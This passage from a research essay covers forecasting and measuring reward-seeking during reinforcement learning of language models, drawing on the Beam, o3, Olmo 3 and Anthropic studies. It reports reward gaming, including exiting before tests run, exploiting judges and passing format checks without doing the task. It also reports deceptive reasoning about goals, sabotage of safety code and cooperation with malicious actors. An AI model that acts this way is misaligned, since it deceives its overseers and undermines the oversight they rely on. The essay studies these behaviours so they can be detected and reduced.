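- The true reward shares the proxy's flaw, as when both sets of unit tests omit empty inputs. More training data won't reveal the error, as Moya and colleagues proved, so the researchers need a separate source of information about correctness.
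- People could reasonably disagree about the true reward. Pan and colleagues count the larger diabetes agents as gaming because they reduce health risk at a higher cost. Laidlaw and colleagues made the opposite choice in their diabetes environment.
- The tasks give the shortcut no room to spread. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation on easy problems, even at exposures well above the level at which it began on hard ones, where a successful cheat earns a larger advantage.
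- Nobody reads the rollouts. Some of Pan and colleagues' Riverraid agents, which earned reward for surviving without shooting, exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level. The researchers hadn't planned this shortcut, and a score for survival alone would have made it look like skilful flying.
- The shortcut is much simpler than the one that worries the company. Countdown-Code covers open tampering within a single response. An agent that hides its tampering over a long task needs a different test, and eventually a check against production runs.

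## Checking predictions against large training runs

In November 2026 Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters, after more than 100 million rollouts of reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) briefly describes how Reflection AI forecast which behaviours training would make more common, and compares the forecasts with hundreds of the company's own runs.

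### How Reflection made its forecasts

The company first trained the model on example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The researchers then measured two numbers before any reinforcement learning, by sampling a few dozen groups of rollouts and scoring them with the reward function they planned to use. A behaviour's starting frequency, $p$, is the share of rollouts that show it. Its selective advantage, $g$, is the average reward of those rollouts minus the average reward of the others, divided by the standard deviation of rewards within a group.

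GRPO gives rollouts with the behaviour an average advantage of $(1-p)g$ and the others an average of $-pg$. If each kind moves in proportion to its share times its average advantage, the log-odds $L$ of the behaviour change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,p(1-p).$$

The product $\kappa\eta$ is a single learning constant that depends on the training recipe. The researchers fitted it to one completed run and reused it for the others. A behaviour with positive $g$ should spread, one with negative $g$ should fade, and one with $g$ near zero should stay at its starting frequency.

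Reflection AI calls this a replicator-type equation, but the factor $p(1-p)$ makes it the softmax rule derived earlier. The difference between the two rules matters mainly for rare behaviours, where it is very large. The table compares the rules on three invented cases over 500 steps. It uses $\kappa\eta=0.02$ for the softmax rule and sets the replicator rule's constant so that both give the same answer in the first row.

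| Behaviour | Start | $g$ | Softmax forecast | Replicator forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needless formatting that the reward favours | 40% | +0.5 | 84% | 84% |
| The same habit after a change in the reward | 40% | −0.5 | 12% | 8% |
| Recognising the unit tests | 0.1% | +2 | 0.1% | 79% |

A company that had checked its equation only on formatting would have seen good results with either rule. But for the coding agent's cheat, one rule predicts almost no change, while the other predicts that the cheat will take over.

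### What the 318 runs tested

Reflection's main numerical result is about the reward. The baseline was pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. If each attempt succeeds 10% of the time, pass@8 is $1-0.9^8$, or 57%. Training can only reinforce successes that occur, so pass@k, averaged over tasks, gives a rough ceiling on how far the average reward can rise, but no information about how fast the reward approaches it.

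The company's equation adds the speed:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R,$$

where $R$ is the average reward and $\sigma_R$ the standard deviation of rewards within a group. A task that the model passes half the time has a standard deviation of 0.5, and one that it passes 1% of the time has about 0.1, so the reward should climb five times as fast on the first.

Different parts of Beam's reward targeted different principles, such as honesty about what the model knows. Across 318 runs, the equation's forecast gains in these components had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for the pass@k ceiling alone. Squaring these correlations shows that a straight-line fit would explain 62% of the variation using the equation and 21% using the ceiling. That is a large improvement for a method with one fitted constant. However, doubling every forecast would leave the correlation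 unchanged, so it tests which gains would be larger more than how large they would be.

The result for rewards is weaker evidence for the forecasts of behaviour than it may seem, because the two equations follow from slightly different rules. If passing and failing each have their own softmax score, the behaviour equation implies that the pass rate grows at $2\kappa\eta\sigma_R^3$, whereas the replicator rule gives $\kappa\eta\sigma_R$. The softmax rate is half the replicator rate at a pass rate of 50%, and about fifty times slower at 1%. The 318 runs therefore test the replicator kind of equation, not the softmax kind used to forecast misbehaviour.

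A more basic limitation for studying reward gaming is that the equation forecasts the proxy reward. If the coding agent raised its pass rate by learning to recognise the tests, the gain would still match the forecast, and the prediction would count as successful.

The forecasts of misbehaviour are more relevant to reward gaming. Using the same constant and only measurements made before training, the behaviour equation predicted whether various misbehaviours, as detected by a grader, would increase or decrease under different reward functions. The company used these predictions to design filters and changes to the reward. It named heavy use of templates and unnecessary markdown formatting as targets. These behaviours are very different from tampering with a test file. They are visible in the model's output and occur often enough to measure.

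A few dozen groups would be too few to measure a rare cheat. A shortcut with a frequency of 0.1% would be absent from a sample of 40 groups of 16 rollouts 53% of the time, and the modeller would then have no estimate of its selective advantage. The learning constant was also fitted to one laboratory's training recipe, so another developer would have to fit its own. The 318 runs are not independent tests, because they share a model family and a set of graders.

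Other parts of the same report describe gaming that the researchers noticed only after it had happened. They first rewarded factual answers on a five-level scale that gave extra credit for confidence and smaller penalties for hedged mistakes. The policy learned to exploit the judge, which inferred confidence from wording, so the company switched to a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer, and 0 for a wrong answer. In another environment, Python programs checked whether answers followed instructions about length or format. When these checks were the only source of reward, the model passed them without doing the task, so the researchers added a second judge that also had to approve an answer before it received any reward.

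The equation does not cover one case in the report. The company trained the model on tasks where it had to ask a simulated user for missing information, and the model then began asking needless follow-up questions in ordinary conversations. Penalties in the conversation reward reduced the habit, but a forecast based only on the selective advantage of follow-up questions in conversation would not have shown that it came from the other tasks.

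A growth equation can also only predict a behaviour that someone has already named. Ai2, the institute that develops the open Olmo models, describes an alternative by the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire analysed the preference data used to train Olmo 3 and predicted changes in behaviour before a full run. The analysis found shifts that nobody had thought to test for, including a greater willingness to write fan fiction in which a character's flatulence kills fish. The method works on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, which exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own data during training, so a similar method would have less to inspect in advance.

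### Breaking a change in behaviour into its causes

On 3 December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, published a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The group includes Meinke, who wrote *Physics of RL*. According to Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), the researchers aim to quantify the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, because most arguments about these pressures have so far been qualitative. The researchers report verifying the framework across several training pipelines and models.

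A simple decomposition of the policy gradient illustrates the idea, though it does not reproduce theirs. Each training step multiplies each rollout's advantage by the direction of parameter change that makes that rollout more likely, then averages over all rollouts. We can split the rollouts from one environment $j$ into those with the trait and those without. Within each group, the average of this product equals the average advantage times the average direction, plus the covariance between the two. The average direction for the group with the trait is the one that raises the trait's log-probability fastest, and the same holds for the trait's absence in the other group.

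Write $p_j$ for the trait's frequency in environment $j$, $s_j$ for its selective advantage there, $\nabla L_j$ for the direction that raises its log-odds fastest, and $w_j$ for the environment's share of training. Adding up the pieces gives the change in the trait's log-odds in an environment $e$ after one small step of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta L_e\approx\eta\sum_j w_j\Bigl[\,p_j(1-p_j)\,s_j\,(\nabla L_e\cdot\nabla L_j)+\nabla L_e\cdot c_j\Bigr].$$

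In the first term, $p_j(1-p_j)s_j$ is selection in environment $j$, and the product of the two directions is the carry-over from $j$ to $e$. With a single environment and two softmax scores, that product is 2 and the formula reduces to the softmax rule. Beam's needless follow-up questions fit this term because they earned reward in one environment and the change carried over to another.

The vector $c_j$ collects the covariances. It is there because training also favours better rollouts over worse ones among those that share the trait, and the resulting parameter changes may affect the trait too. Suppose the coding agent's longer attempts succeed more often and also tend to include discussion of how the tests work. Discussing the tests can then become more common even if it never helps the agent pass.

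This formula is an accounting identity, so it holds for any network and any reward, provided the step is small. If researchers measure every term during a run and the sum matches the observed change, they have shown that their measurements are accurate and that the small-step approximation holds for real training steps. They can then calculate how much of a rise in a bad trait came from direct reward and how much came from elsewhere. The match doesn't test a prediction that the trait would rise, because the sum would also have matched if the trait had fallen or stayed the same.

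A forecast requires a further assumption about how the terms will change. For example, the coding agent's cheat starts at 5%, with an advantage of 0.4 because honest attempts pass 60% of the time. If that advantage stays fixed, the softmax rule predicts that the cheat will reach 50% after 31 units of time. If honest attempts had already improved to a 90% pass rate, the advantage would be 0.1 and the same rise would take 124 units. The identity is correct at every moment in both cases, but a forecast of the second case based on the first measurement would be wrong by a factor of four.

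Reflection's method is a forecast in this sense. It holds $g$ at its starting value and leaves out the carry-over and the covariances, so its prediction could have been wrong. When a paper reports a match between a decomposition and a training run, it is also worth checking whether the researchers measured the terms before the change they were explaining or during it.

### Varied training with a fixed budget

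The illustrative formula also predicts that, with total computing power fixed, more varied training should favour strategies that work across environments. Reward-seeking may be one of these strategies.

To see why, divide a fixed amount of training equally among $M$ environments. A local skill improves only when the agent practises in that skill's own environment, so its progress is proportional to $1/M$. Suppose a general strategy has the same advantage everywhere and carries over to every other environment at a tenth of full strength. Its progress in each environment is proportional to

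$$\frac{1+0.1\,(M-1)}{M}.$$

With one environment, the general strategy and the local skill improve equally fast. With 10, the general strategy improves 1.9 times as fast as the local skill, and with 100, 10.9 times as fast. Both improve more slowly as the budget is spread over more environments, but the general strategy never drops below a tenth of its original speed.

Fixing the training budget makes this prediction cleaner than the one in *Physics of RL*, where each added environment also added training. The prediction still depends on the strategy helping in most environments. If reasoning about the grader helped in half of them and did equal harm in the other half, the effects would cancel and the variety of environments would make no difference.

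A direct test would be to train copies of one model with the same number of rollouts, some copies on ten environments and others on a thousand, and compare how much each copy acts on its beliefs about the grader.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues developed a way to make that last comparison while studying OpenAI's o3. They found that a late snapshot's honesty depended on what it believed the grader rewards. Their method was to fine-tune two copies of each snapshot on invented papers, news articles and textbook passages. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

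The opposing authority is there for a reason. As Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a model that learns only about the grader's taste might write more comprehensions because it infers that users want them too, or because the documents kept mentioning them. They define the grader gap as

$$\text{rate}_f(G_f,D_{\neg f})-\text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f},D_f),$$

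where the first term is how often the model shows feature $f$ when it believes that the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other authority $D$ wants the opposite, and the second is how often it does so when the preferences are swapped.

We can relate this number to the growth models by assuming that a share $p$ of rollouts follow the grader, a share $q$ follow the other authority and the rest ignore both. The rollouts that ignore both contribute equally to the two rates, so the gap between the rates equals $p-q$. The promise-breaking rates reported earlier (40% and 24% for the early snapshot, 87% and 9% for the late one) give gaps of 16 and 78 points. Since $q$ can't exceed the lower rate, between 16% and 40% of the early snapshot's rollouts followed the grader, and between 78% and 87% of the late snapshot's did.

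Højmark and colleagues gathered more systematic evidence from coding style. They measured three features (comprehensions, double quotation marks and defensive coding) in 14 coding evaluations, using about 1,800 samples to calculate each evaluation's gap. On average, the grader gap rose from early to late snapshots, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents instead put users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation in conflict with each other, the gaps stayed small and changed comparatively little.

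The researchers conclude that the change is specific to the grader. That is the most natural reading, but these controls don't rule out that training made the model more responsive to any belief the documents instil. Suppose an early snapshot follows the grader in 30% of rollouts and the user in 15%, and training doubles its responsiveness to every such belief. The grader gap would rise from 15 to 30 points, while the gap between two equally influential authorities would stay at zero. Comparing the separate rates as well as the gaps would help distinguish the two explanations.

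Højmark and colleagues also checked the measurement on models whose tendencies they knew. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to game its reward, the average gap for comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 in the unmodified model. A version of Kimi K2.5 trained for the same purpose showed a much smaller change, which they note is consistent with Redwood's view of how deeply each model had internalised reward gaming. When they trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b to flatter the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership respectively, each copy favoured its own target on short Python tasks.

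On the early snapshot, fine-tuning on either set of documents reduced promise-breaking to well below its original rate, perhaps because documents about honesty make honesty more salient whichever side they favour. The difference between the two resulting rates is therefore easier to interpret than either rate alone.

Reading the agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for this procedure. On evaluations for reward-seeking, two o3 snapshots reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action the grader favoured in 39–42%. A model such as *Physics of RL*, which classifies each rollout by whether it reasons about reward, needs some estimate of how many rollouts do so without showing it in the text.

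These results fit the prediction that reward-seeking spreads during training, but they don't support any one equation over the others, because almost any growth model predicts that a trait with a positive selective advantage will spread. To test a particular equation, researchers would need to measure the advantage of following the grader in o3's training environments, use the early gaps to forecast the later ones, and compare the forecasts with the measured gaps. To test the claim about variety, they would need at least two runs that differ in variety.

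### The attempt on Olmo 3

In December 2026, vigji, a participant in the AI safety research course ARENA, tried the same measurement on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) reports that the effect did not replicate. The code, the documents and every output were released.

The two studies also differ in how their models were trained. Højmark and colleagues compared several points within one long capabilities-focused run that included no safety training. Olmo 3 went through supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO) before reinforcement learning, and those earlier stages can change how a model reasons about being evaluated. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model says it may be in a test. The rate was about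 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with reinforcement learning. About three additional weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it between two releases of the 32-billion-parameter model.

Reinforcement learning does seem to make Olmo 3 more aware of evaluation, at least in what it writes. But a model can recognize a test without being motivated by how it is graded, and the negative result suggests that Olmo 3 did not gain this motivation along with the awareness.

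Several explanations fit that result. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too uniform for reward-seeking to spread, which would be consistent with *Physics of RL*. DPO may have made the tendency too rare for a softmax-like process to amplify it in the time available. The documents may also have changed o3's beliefs more than Olmo's, in which case the measurement would show a small gap whatever the model's motives were. To check this, a researcher could train a copy of Olmo to flatter its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, and see whether the method detects it. It would also help to check that the copies can recall what the documents claimed.

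The negative result counts against the simple claim that reinforcement learning with a verifier always produces reward-seeking. It counts much less against *Physics of RL*, partly because of a weakness in the paper's model. Without measured values for the starting frequency, the carry-over or the variety of the environments, the model is consistent with both a rise in reward-seeking in o3 and no rise in Olmo. Olmo is better suited to measuring these values because outsiders can inspect its training data and take measurements at published stages of its training.

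### When gaming spreads to other misconduct

The growth equation for a single behaviour predicts that a behaviour with no selective advantage will stay at its starting frequency. This should hold for sabotage if the reward ignores it. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports an experiment that contradicts this prediction.

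Researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it ways to game coding tasks, either by training it on synthetic documents or by describing the methods in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training, chosen because they could be gamed. One shortcut was to exit the Python program with a success code before the tests ran, so that the test system recorded a pass.

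The model learned to game the environments, as the researchers expected. At the same point in training, its scores also worsened on tests for kinds of misconduct that training had never rewarded. When asked simple questions about its goals, it reasoned deceptively in about half of its responses, pretending to be well behaved to hide its aims. When the researchers had it work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, in ways that would have made gaming harder to detect. It also cooperated with malicious actors.

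Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but the misconduct persisted in agentic tasks. A modeller would therefore need a separate misconduct rate for each setting, since an average over both would hide the problem.

The decomposition described earlier can accommodate the spread, but only by adding terms. For two traits, gaming ($H$) and sabotage ($B$), selection for gaming in environment $j$ changes the log-odds of sabotage in environment $e$ by an amount proportional to

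$$p^H_j(1-p^H_j)\,s^H_j\,(\nabla L^B_e\cdot\nabla L^H_j).$$

Sabotage can grow with no advantage of its own if the parameter changes that favour gaming also favour sabotage. The factor that measures this link is a property of the network, and the reward function does not determine its size or sign. With ten behaviours there are 90 such factors in each pair of environments, and all of them may change during training.

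One of Anthropic's most effective remedies was inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt tells the model that gaming is acceptable in this setting. The model still gamed its reward in more than 99% of cases, but its misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%. Runs with and without this prompt have the same reward function and nearly the same frequency of gaming, so a formal model based only on rewards and frequencies must make the same predictions for both. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a model learns something about what sort of agent it is when it cheats against instructions, but learns only how to do the task when it has permission. The remedy is incomplete, since Højmark and colleagues cite later work in which inoculation still led to undesirable behaviour.

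The effect does not seem to depend on Anthropic's models or environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports misconduct alongside gaming in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model. The most egregious examples came from runs where the prompt described the shortcuts, but some runs that used synthetic documents had higher overall rates. In one comparison, misconduct was more common in runs where the model reasoned about the shortcut, but those runs also differed from the others in whether training applied a penalty.

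These Olmo runs also help interpret the negative result on Olmo 3. A model from the same family can acquire broad misconduct when it knows about shortcuts and is trained on tasks that reward them, so the family is probably not immune. An engineer could forecast this for the coding agent by briefly training a copy on tasks with a known shortcut, with and without permission in the prompt to use it, and measuring how much deception and sabotage change on other tasks for each percentage point of gaming. That would give an estimate of the missing factors at one stage of training, but only for the kinds of misconduct the engineer tested.
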